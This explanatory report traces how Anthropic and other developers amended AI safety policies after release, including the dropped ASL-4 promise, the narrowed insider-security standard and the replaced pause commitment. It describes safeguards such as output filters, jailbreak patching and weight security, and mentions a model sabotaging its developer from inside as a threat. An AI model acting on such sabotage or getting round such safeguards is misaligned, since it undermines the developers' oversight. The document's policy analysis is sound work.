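# Changing an AI developer's release commitments after the system is deployed

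## What developers promise at release, and how the promises can change later

A release commitment is any stated condition on releasing an AI model or keeping it available. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind state these conditions in published safety policies, rules for users, contracts and licences, and legislatures add others by law. A developer usually has to write its conditions before it knows exactly what a model will be able to do or who will depend on it. The developer may therefore want to change them later, after customers, governments and the public have acted on the original version.

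AI developers began publishing safety policies of this kind in September 2023, when Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares the twelve policies then in print. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve include provisions for updating the policy itself.

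### The six instruments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developer addresses it to the public, but nobody outside the company signs it, so no outside party has a contract to enforce, and the company can amend it alone. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as voluntary, and the remedies for a breach are mostly internal. Staff can report suspected noncompliance anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on those reports, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months in a new version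 of the policy.

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and customers accept it along with the terms of service. The developer usually reserves the right to amend it. The remedies mostly favour the developer, which can block or drop a customer who breaks the rules, while a customer who dislikes a new rule can do little except leave. Longer contracts often incorporate the policy by reference. For example, Anthropic's terms for schools allow use of its services only in compliance with the Usage Policy, so a later edit to the policy may change a school's obligations without the school signing anything new.

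A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, describes how a developer wants its models to act. Of the commitments developers make at release, this kind gives outsiders the least basis for holding the developer to it. The specification is public but isn't an agreement with another party, the developer can rewrite it at will, and if a model departs from it, the usual response is more training.

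A negotiated contract has two named parties, typically the developer and a government or large company, and neither can ordinarily change the terms without the other's agreement. If one party breaches the contract, the other can seek the usual legal remedies, such as damages or termination. A large enough customer can also act outside the contract. During a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over Anthropic's terms, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, as the Washington Examiner reported in *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

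Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for others to download and run independently. A licence sets the terms between the developer and whoever downloads them. The developer can attach new terms to its next release and sue downloaders who break the old ones, but it generally cannot change the terms on copies already downloaded, and it cannot switch those copies off.

A developer owes its duties under a statute to the state. Only the legislature can amend the statute, and public authorities enforce it, commonly through fines. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) also covers safety frameworks. In the passage that METR quotes, it requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. Anthropic keeps its voluntary promises separate from these legal duties, and states in Version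 3.4 that it deals with requirements such as those of SB 53 in separate compliance documents. To know whether a particular promise has legal force, a reader has to check which document contains it.

### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a described level of model ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as filtering its answers or protecting its weights from theft. A threshold is usually the "if" half of an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to take a stated measure if a stated event (the trigger) occurs.

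Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quoted in December 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches this threshold if it can give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI can hold such a model back or release it with filters that reliably stop requests for this help, but releasing it without safeguards would break the commitment. At a higher threshold, "Critical", OpenAI needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

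The practical effect of such a commitment depends on judging whether the trigger has occurred and whether the safeguards are good enough. In a voluntary framework, the developer normally makes both judgements. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, except in some cases that depend on competitors' risks.

People also disagree about how firmly an if-then commitment binds a company that can rewrite it. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it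 might drop key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily have got the impression of a stronger commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI judged that, on balance, being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company will not follow, though it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

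The warning makes it hard to call a revision a breach. But people may still act on the expectation that the developer will keep its commitment, and suffer a loss when it changes. A policy that opens with the words "public commitment" invites a good deal of this reliance, and a clause allowing revision removes only some of it.

### Changing the rule and changing the system

Amending a commitment changes only its text. The model responds to users as before until the developer changes the running system, which it can do directly only for a hosted model, meaning one that runs on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners. Developers can constrain a hosted model after release in six main ways.

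| Measure | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Output filters, which check requests and answers as they pass | Block a whole class of request without any change to the model | Remove the underlying ability, catch every disguised request, or avoid stopping some legitimate work |
| Access checks on who the user is | Reserve a risky ability for people the developer has vetted | Predict what a vetted user will do, or stop someone with a stolen account |
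| Altered standing instructions, the text a developer places ahead of each conversation | Change behaviour quickly and cheaply across a service | Guarantee that the model follows them when a user pushes hard against them |
| Retraining | Change the model's own tendencies, including where no filter runs | Work overnight, leave all other behaviour untouched, or prove that an ability has gone |
| Routing to another model | Send risky requests to a weaker model while the service continues | Perform better than the system that picks out the requests, or give customers the model they chose |
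| Withdrawal | End all use through the developer's own service | Undo what users have already obtained, or spare customers who built products on the model |

None of these reaches a copy of the weights that someone has stolen.

Developers combine several safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for the safeguards it was building under the name ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), its next level of protection. Most users would get the standard safeguards, and Anthropic would check the trustworthiness and purpose of partners who needed something different. Filters would score each answer while the model was still producing it, so that the system could intervene before the answer was finished. A model that needed little computing power would scan conversations afterwards and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. When somebody found a new jailbreak (a way of getting round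 the safeguards), Anthropic would patch it, or alter the model's prompting until a patch was ready. It would then retrain the filters on the new pattern, which is a much smaller job than retraining the model.

The same episode shows why a rule may change long before the system does. The version of the policy that called for ASL-3 protections at certain thresholds took effect on 15 October 2024, while Anthropic's teams were still developing the safeguards. A board can adopt a policy in an afternoon, but building a filter requires data and testing, and training a new model takes months. Many rules also concern a model that does not exist yet, so there is no system to change until that model is built.

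A developer's written policy can also follow a change in its software. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Its ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models took effect about fifteen months later, on 12 November 2026, the Hindustan Times reported in *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* In a notice quoted in another Hindustan Times article, *AI has feelings?*, Anthropic described the ban as in line with a step it had already taken.

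A company can also tighten its practice without amending its policy. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that this moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic had already left room for such a step in Version 3.4, where it states that it may pause in cases the policy does not cover. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The two accounts need not conflict, since a company can delay training, pause releases, or do both.

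### Four dates

Whether a change looks like foresight or like backing out depends largely on its timing. Four dates help establish this: when the developer adopted the rule, when its trigger first seemed near, when the trigger was reached, and when the developer released the system. A dispute is hard to describe without these dates, though theories differ on how much weight each should carry.

Anthropic adopted the current wording of its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026. One way the threshold can be met is if automating research doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year yields as much as two would have at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain in all. At double the pace, the gain in a year is 81-fold (nine times nine).

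On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in the amended prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. The company assessed that Mythos 5.2 itself had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. On 10 November it filed a further amendment stating that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that quotes both filings, Anthropic based this determination on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. The determination is consistent with the assessment of Mythos 5.2 because the rule allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it either observes or expects.

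In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. If the models had crossed it, they did so within a week of the July rewording, or even before it, rather than four months afterwards. That timing would not prove a motive, and Anthropic's stated reason for the rewording was that the threshold had proved difficult to define in workable terms. Still, a dispute over when a rule changed may depend on a measurement that outsiders cannot fully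 check, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it has in the past recognised a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define at least one tier of risk that the model has not reached. This is one way to set a rule before a model reaches the threshold that triggers it.

### Tightening and loosening

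A change tightens a commitment if it requires more of the party that has to keep it, and loosens the commitment if it requires less. Telling which has happened therefore depends on knowing who that party is. For example, the usage policy of November 2026 requires a human with authority to review and change Claude's recommendations in certain health, legal and financial uses, which tightens the requirements for firms that use Claude in these ways.

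A single change can benefit some people and disadvantage others. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic must show the fully unredacted text of its risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, so many employees lost their right to see it. The same amendment requires Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, where it has removed material from the public version, although Anthropic notes that its previous report already met the new standard. Access checks often have similarly mixed effects. They add a step for every user, but those who pass may get a model with fewer filters, an exemption that Anthropic lists among its safeguards for trusted users.

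### Who may amend: Anthropic's procedure

An amendment procedure sets out who may change a commitment, what approval they need, what notice they must give, and how they must record the change. Under Version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

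This procedure requires more than editing a web page does, but it leaves considerable gaps. The company need only publish an amendment on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. The officer who helps propose amendments also makes the judgement calls about what the existing text means. The same procedure applies whether an amendment tightens or loosens a commitment, and whether the commitment's trigger is years away or near.

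Anthropic has to consult the Trust to change the policy, but it doesn't need the Trust's approval, as it does for some other decisions under the policy. It needs approval to choose the outside reviewers of its risk reports, and explicit approval for a risk report that justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. Even these stronger powers may have limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

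Anthropic publishes its policy changes but documents some in more detail than others. Its policy page lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and offers a marked-up comparison for five of the eight amendments. It offers none for Version 3.0, the comprehensive rewrite. Its change log entry for that version is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate announcement, in which Anthropic (2026) discusses its reasons, while the entry for the much smaller Version 3.4 lists five numbered changes.

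This procedure does not cover some of the company's plans. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. It does not name anyone who must approve a change to a goal. Anthropic commits to trying not to lower a goal merely because it cannot meet it, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the old wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified.

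## Anthropic, 2025: requirements narrowed shortly before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It was the first model the company put under ASL-3 protections, because Anthropic could not rule out that it would help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy twice in the eight weeks before the release. On 31 March it dropped a promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, in advance. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it reduced the range of employees against whom ASL-3 security had to protect the model's weights.

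### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. Those cover existing pathogens, but ASL-4 would cover systems that nobody had built, and the company thought any early definition would soon be out of date. Anthropic (2023) therefore promised to define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately and ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3".

In the detailed wording, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 capabilities, and the tests that would give early warning of them, before it continued to train any model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. That deadline comes well before release. It is less clear whether the promise covered ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic explained in a footnote that a safety level mainly means a set of safety measures, which suggests that safeguards were included, but the more specific passages mention only capabilities and tests.

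The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) moved the deadline from training to deployment. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required its staff to argue in writing that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained the new approach to testing in the change log but did not mention the later deadline.

Anthropic ended the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). The company wrote in the change log that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define each level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the level below. It reasoned that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so the commitment would add needless complexity.

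| Version | What Anthropic undertook to do about the next level | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Define ASL-4 capabilities and the tests that would give warning of them | Before training an ASL-3 model |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Add thresholds for ASL-4 and assess the model against them | Before deploying a model past an ASL-3 threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Reconsider all the thresholds, add any that the upgraded safeguards could not handle, and check that the model falls short of them | Whenever it upgrades to a new set of safeguards |

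Anthropic's thresholds support part of this reasoning. A model that could help amateurs make weapons needed both ASL-3 security and ASL-3 deployment safeguards. A model that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher needed ASL-3 security and a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, but not the deployment safeguards. A single scale of levels does not fit these different requirements well. However, Anthropic could have written separate warning tests for each threshold, so its reason does not explain why it gave up the tests as well as the levels.

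The March version also delivered some of what Anthropic had promised in 2023 by setting out two thresholds for which the company expected to need ASL-4 protection. One, new in this version, was the ability to give substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The other, split off from an existing threshold, was a dramatic acceleration of AI development. Anthropic defined this as two years' progress in one, or roughly a 1,000-fold annual increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), compared with about 35-fold in an average year. The company left most details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update.

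### Whether Anthropic disclosed the change clearly

Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, publicly criticized the dropped promise on the day of the release in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The report argued that Anthropic had never publicly defined ASL-4, even though it was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and had announced that the model did not need ASL-4 protection. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete included this response but noted that the warning tests were still missing.

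The spokesperson's answer was only partly right. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic still promised to set ASL-4 thresholds and to assess an ASL-3 model against them before deployment. According to Anthropic's change log, the company abandoned the commitment in March 2025.

The two sides also disagreed about how clearly Anthropic had disclosed the change. Obsolete amended its article to say that readers could find the change in a marked-up PDF linked from Anthropic's version history, though the web page did not flag it. One reader commented that the article should also say that Anthropic had recorded the change in its change log and adopted a replacement commitment. On the web page, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" that clarify which thresholds need more than ASL-3 safeguards. The page mentions the new commitment to re-evaluate thresholds, but not the commitment it replaced.

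Anthropic plainly disclosed the change at the end of the policy. But the company had set up a web page to tell the public about developments in the policy, and readers who relied on the summary there would not have learned that Anthropic had dropped a promise.

Under a repost of the Obsolete article, another reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise. The company had called its ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional" and had not established that the model was past the threshold. The 2023 wording leaves little room for this defence, because the duty arose when a model set off warning tests that Anthropic intended to go off before a model became dangerous. By May 2025, though, the promise was no longer in force, so the release could not breach it. Critics can still object that Anthropic withdrew the promise shortly before it would have applied.

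### Which employees the security standard covered

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal model weights. These attackers include hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. A footnote limits how the standard applies to employees, and Anthropic rewrote that footnote in May.

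Under the October 2024 footnote, Anthropic would mitigate "most insider risk" and exclude only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Under the new footnote, it would mitigate "basic insider risk" and exclude "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". An insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised now falls outside the standard, whereas previously an insider had to be both.

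Anthropic also defined a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. An engineer with no particular skill at theft would count as sophisticated if she could request an hour of access to such a system. The standard still covers employees who neither have nor can request such access.

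The main text already excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and gave insider compromise as an example of how they might do so. Excluding state-compromised insiders was therefore a smaller change than the one concerning employees who act for themselves, for a criminal group or for a competitor.

Criminal groups and corporate espionage teams were still on the list of attackers that Anthropic had to resist. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who criticised the amendment the day after the release, pointed out that such attackers typically hack an insider and use that person's access. If the exclusion applied to a large share of technical staff, he doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime without meeting the old standard.

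Anthropic's website called the amendment "a minor revision". Whether it was minor depends largely on how many employees have access to the relevant systems or can request it, and Anthropic gave no figure in the policy or the version history. Greenblatt guessed that the share could be high because the phrase "systems that process model weights" might cover almost any direct work on a model, but he had no figures either. In 2023 Anthropic had expected most updates to be incremental. It had envisaged "a substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, and it claimed no emergency in May 2025.

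After the amendment, Anthropic no longer had to show that its controls would stop an employee who already had access. The amendment did not require the company to remove any protection, and Anthropic may well have kept all the measures described in its non-binding plans of October 2024: a structured insider threat programme, approval by more than one person for access to weights, and temporary instead of permanent access.

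### The threat-model argument

Anthropic defended the change by explaining how it thought each kind of catastrophe would happen. The ASL-3 threshold for weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, and the company was worried about a large number of them using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the relatively few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to the risk. At the threshold for automated research, it saw the main danger as a model sabotaging its developer from inside, which generally does not require anyone to steal the model.

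The weapons part of this argument is reasonable but incomplete. Even if few people could steal the weights, many could eventually use them. One employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy that Anthropic could not patch. Greenblatt made the related point that people may steal a model for its commercial value, copies may then spread, and users may get more out of those copies as techniques improve.

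Greenblatt found the research part less convincing. A model that can replace an entry-level researcher could speed up the work of a careless or hostile developer that obtained it. ASL-3 security also has to be enough until a model reaches the next threshold, so the same standard would apply to systems much more capable than Opus 4. Still, he was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security matters less for the weapons threshold. He did not consider a temporary drop in security for Opus 4 very serious, and he thought most other companies' policies were worse.

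If theft contributes little to the weapons risk, as Anthropic argued, that is also a reason to relax protection against outside criminals, but version 2.2 still requires that protection. The company could have argued that stopping people who need access for their work is much harder than stopping outsiders, and not worth the effort at this level of risk, but it did not make that case in the change log.

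### Whether Anthropic had met the old standard

Under the policy, Anthropic must treat a model as past a threshold unless it can show otherwise. If the required safeguards are not ready, it can use interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If interim measures cannot reduce the security risk enough, it must delete the weights. It must also pause training on any model of comparable or greater capability until it meets the security standard, but it can continue training without meeting the deployment standard. A gap in insider protection could therefore have delayed Anthropic's next models as well as Opus 4.

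Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security met the new wording but not the old, since otherwise it had little reason to change the rule. If the company had concluded before 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection, it might have been in breach of its own policy until the amendment took effect. He acknowledged that Anthropic might instead have met the old standard through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. A late security review might also have exposed a gap, which the company covered until it amended the rule. Or it might have made its decision about the model's capabilities after 14 May, though that would have left only about a week before release. More broadly, he complained that outsiders have to trust the company on all of this.

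The Anthropic replies that Obsolete printed concern the ASL-4 promise. The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time, and cited the company's amendment procedure. That procedure also applied to the insider change, but approval of the change does not show that Anthropic was meeting the earlier requirement. In the comments under the repost, the Obsolete report's author called the insider change "a more significant walkback" than the dropped promise. Anthropic publicly justified the insider change with the threat-model argument, which does not explain the timing.

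### A correction or a convenience

Anthropic had changed rules after missing them before. In October 2024, alongside version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls against version 1.0:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days late, and the new policy doubled the three-month interval.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy without amending the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required. The new policy removed the ambiguity.
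- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic began to track these gaps.
- In one subject area, it had not designed its tests to establish a sixfold safety buffer. The tests were supposed to go off slightly before a model reached the dangerous level, and the buffer was larger than the fourfold growth in effective compute that Anthropic allowed between tests. The new policy asked for informal forecasts instead.

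Anthropic changed the rule in three of these cases, and in the case of the missing techniques it changed its practice. It judged that all four had posed minimal risk, and its reasons for the new rules are plausible. The three-month interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and researchers could not yet measure a buffer with confidence. But because Anthropic had relaxed rules after failing to meet them, the May 2025 amendment looks less like a coincidence. Anthropic admitted the shortfalls when it changed the rules in 2024 but reported none in May 2025, and its earlier openness is weak evidence that there were none.

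One participant in the discussion with Greenblatt defended late changes in principle. The participant argued that a company that cannot foresee risks years ahead will understand them better as the time approaches, and may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. The participant conceded that outsiders struggle to tell an honest judgement from a biased one, and valued voluntary policies more as a record of a company's thinking than as commitments. Greenblatt replied that people can improve a policy only if they have time to comment before it applies, and that a last-minute change leaves them no time to do so. The participant was fairly sympathetic to this, and suggested that companies allow a period for public comment before changing a policy.

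The timing makes it likely that preparations for Opus 4 prompted the amendment. That alone does not show bad faith, because a company is most likely to notice that a rule is too broad when it first has to apply it. Anthropic may even have noticed because it could not comply. Knowing the order of events would help show whether Anthropic was correcting the rule or fitting it to what the company could meet. A correction would be more plausible if an internal analysis questioned the insider requirement before anyone found a gap in compliance, and less plausible if Anthropic failed a security audit under the old standard and then produced a new threat analysis. It would also help to know when Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection and how many employees the new definition excluded.

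Most of this evidence probably exists. The policy requires Anthropic to write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, plan security audits and investigate possible noncompliance. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the capability and safeguards reports before a release. The public receives summaries with sensitive details removed. A summary that assesses security against the policy's 14 May wording would not show whether Anthropic had met the wording in force the day before.

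## Anthropic, 2026: the pause commitment replaced and thresholds redefined

The 2025 amendments kept Anthropic's central promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires the company to publish its safety plans, report regularly on the risks of its models and explain why it is going ahead. The company must delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July, and two of the amendments redefined a capability threshold about two weeks before a major release. In November, Anthropic concluded that it had met one of the redefined thresholds.

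### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 still lists capability thresholds, but the matching safeguards generally no longer have to be ready before Anthropic goes ahead. The company now lists two responses for each threshold: one it plans to carry out regardless of what other companies do, and one it thinks the whole industry should carry out but says it cannot commit to alone.

For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans are nearly the same as its recommendations for the industry. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to keep meeting the industry standard. The plans and recommendations differ more for novel weapons. In March 2025, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 protection for a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme. In version 3.0, it plans protections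 at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, along with advice to policymakers on detecting such threats. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter, in that a developer should be able to argue that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model or steal its weights. This would probably require security at about SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by the research institute RAND.

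Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for the lost requirement. It sets public goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress toward them. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the threats it has considered, the evidence about its models, its safeguards and the remaining risk. In that report, it must also say whether it believes it has crossed any threshold, whether it meets the industry recommendations, and why the benefits justify the risks. If its models pose significant risks, it must acknowledge this even where competitors' models pose the same ones.

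The public could learn more from these reports than it did under the earlier policy. However, a developer can publish a candid account of a serious risk and still release the model. Missing safeguards were a reason to stop under the old rule, but the new one generally requires Anthropic to explain them instead.

### When Anthropic must still delay

Anthropic put its remaining commitments to delay in an appendix and kept them there in version 3.4. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

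| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Whether it must delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as needed, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does so |
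| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic must therefore delay if it is clearly alone in front, or if it is behind and every rival at the frontier is careful. Neither duty applies when several companies, including Anthropic, are close together and at least one rival is careless, because the first requires that Anthropic have no close competitor and the second that no frontier rival be careless. Anthropic may still choose to wait, but the policy does not require it to.

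The duties also apply only to automated research. A model that crossed only the novel-weapons threshold would trigger neither duty, although Anthropic would still have its own planned protections to carry out.

The burden of proof also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise, so uncertainty led to stronger safeguards. Under the appendix, it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations applies and will have to use its judgement. Outsiders will usually know even less about what the company believes its rivals are about to build.

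### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which developers might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but any one of them loses by slowing down alone. The overall risk from AI depends on every frontier company, but the old policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever the others did. If Anthropic could not do so and paused, less careful developers might carry on. Those with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, so the pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic said in February that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

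In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic also reviewed its hopes for the original policy and reported that some had been met. Having to comply had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and it had put ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, which was also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available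 by the time they finish. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than safety.

Finally, Anthropic argued that one company might find the safeguards for later levels impossible to implement alone. As an example, it cited RAND's finding that SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy, so it changed the commitment openly instead.

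The RAND example is about SL5, while Anthropic recommends security at about SL4 for both novel weapons and automated research. SL4 may also be out of reach for a single company, but the RAND finding does not show this.

The argument also relies on the view that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defended this view by appealing to a "Race to the Top", in which a company that attracts staff or customers by adopting a responsible practice gives its rivals a commercial reason to copy it. He argued that this works better for a leading company, though he conceded that being ahead also speeds up the field. He added in a note that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. This weakens the case for keeping pace whatever the consequences, because a company that fell back would lose only part of its influence.

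In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi argues that Anthropic's race to set good examples also draws others into a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considers the safety standards at the "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade. The collective-action argument is much stronger if Anthropic's example substantially improves other companies' standards than if its main effect is to speed up competition.

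### Removing a promise before it becomes costly

The most serious objection is that Anthropic removed the promise to pause just as keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. A commitment to pause matters most when a company would rather not pause. If the company replaces the commitment once compliance threatens its business, the commitment gave outsiders little protection.

Anthropic's statements support much of this. It said that it had met ASL-3 at reasonable cost but might not be able to do the same for higher levels, and that it was restructuring the policy before reaching them. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult".

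Meeting that threshold's requirements would probably have taken little extra work. Anthropic already claimed to have the necessary security, and it had just published a report on sabotage risk that served much the same purpose as the required written case. The next threshold was more demanding. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 protection once AI could bring about two years of progress in one. In November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, it announced that it had met a threshold also based on doubled progress. If the old pause commitment had still applied, the company might by then have had to complete ASL-4 safeguards or stop.

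Supporters of the change can cite the earlier policy's warnings and GovAI's view that honesty was better than a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic also made the change before reaching the higher thresholds and published its reasons the same day.

According to its announcement, Anthropic recognised when it designed the original policy that it would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, but it hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. That hope failed, which is a real change in circumstances and a better reason for revising the policy than inconvenience. But Anthropic had foreseen the problem, and the opening summary of version 2.2 still described a public commitment without making it conditional on government help.

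### Redefining the threshold for automated research

The threshold for automated research now matters more than any other, because it determines which models count as highly capable. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July.

| Version | When Anthropic would consider the threshold met |
|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | When it determined that a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
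| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | When AI doubled the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, as opposed to the productivity of researchers |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | When its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when it observed or expected doubled progress that was plausibly due in large part to automation and seemed likely to lead to further acceleration |

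Anthropic made the April change after readers pointed out that the February wording was ambiguous. "Two years of progress in one" could mean that capabilities improved twice as fast, or only that researchers got twice as much done, and these can differ greatly. In Anthropic's illustration, doubling the rate of progress turns a normal year's ninefold gain (3 × 3, for computing power and algorithms) into an 81-fold gain.

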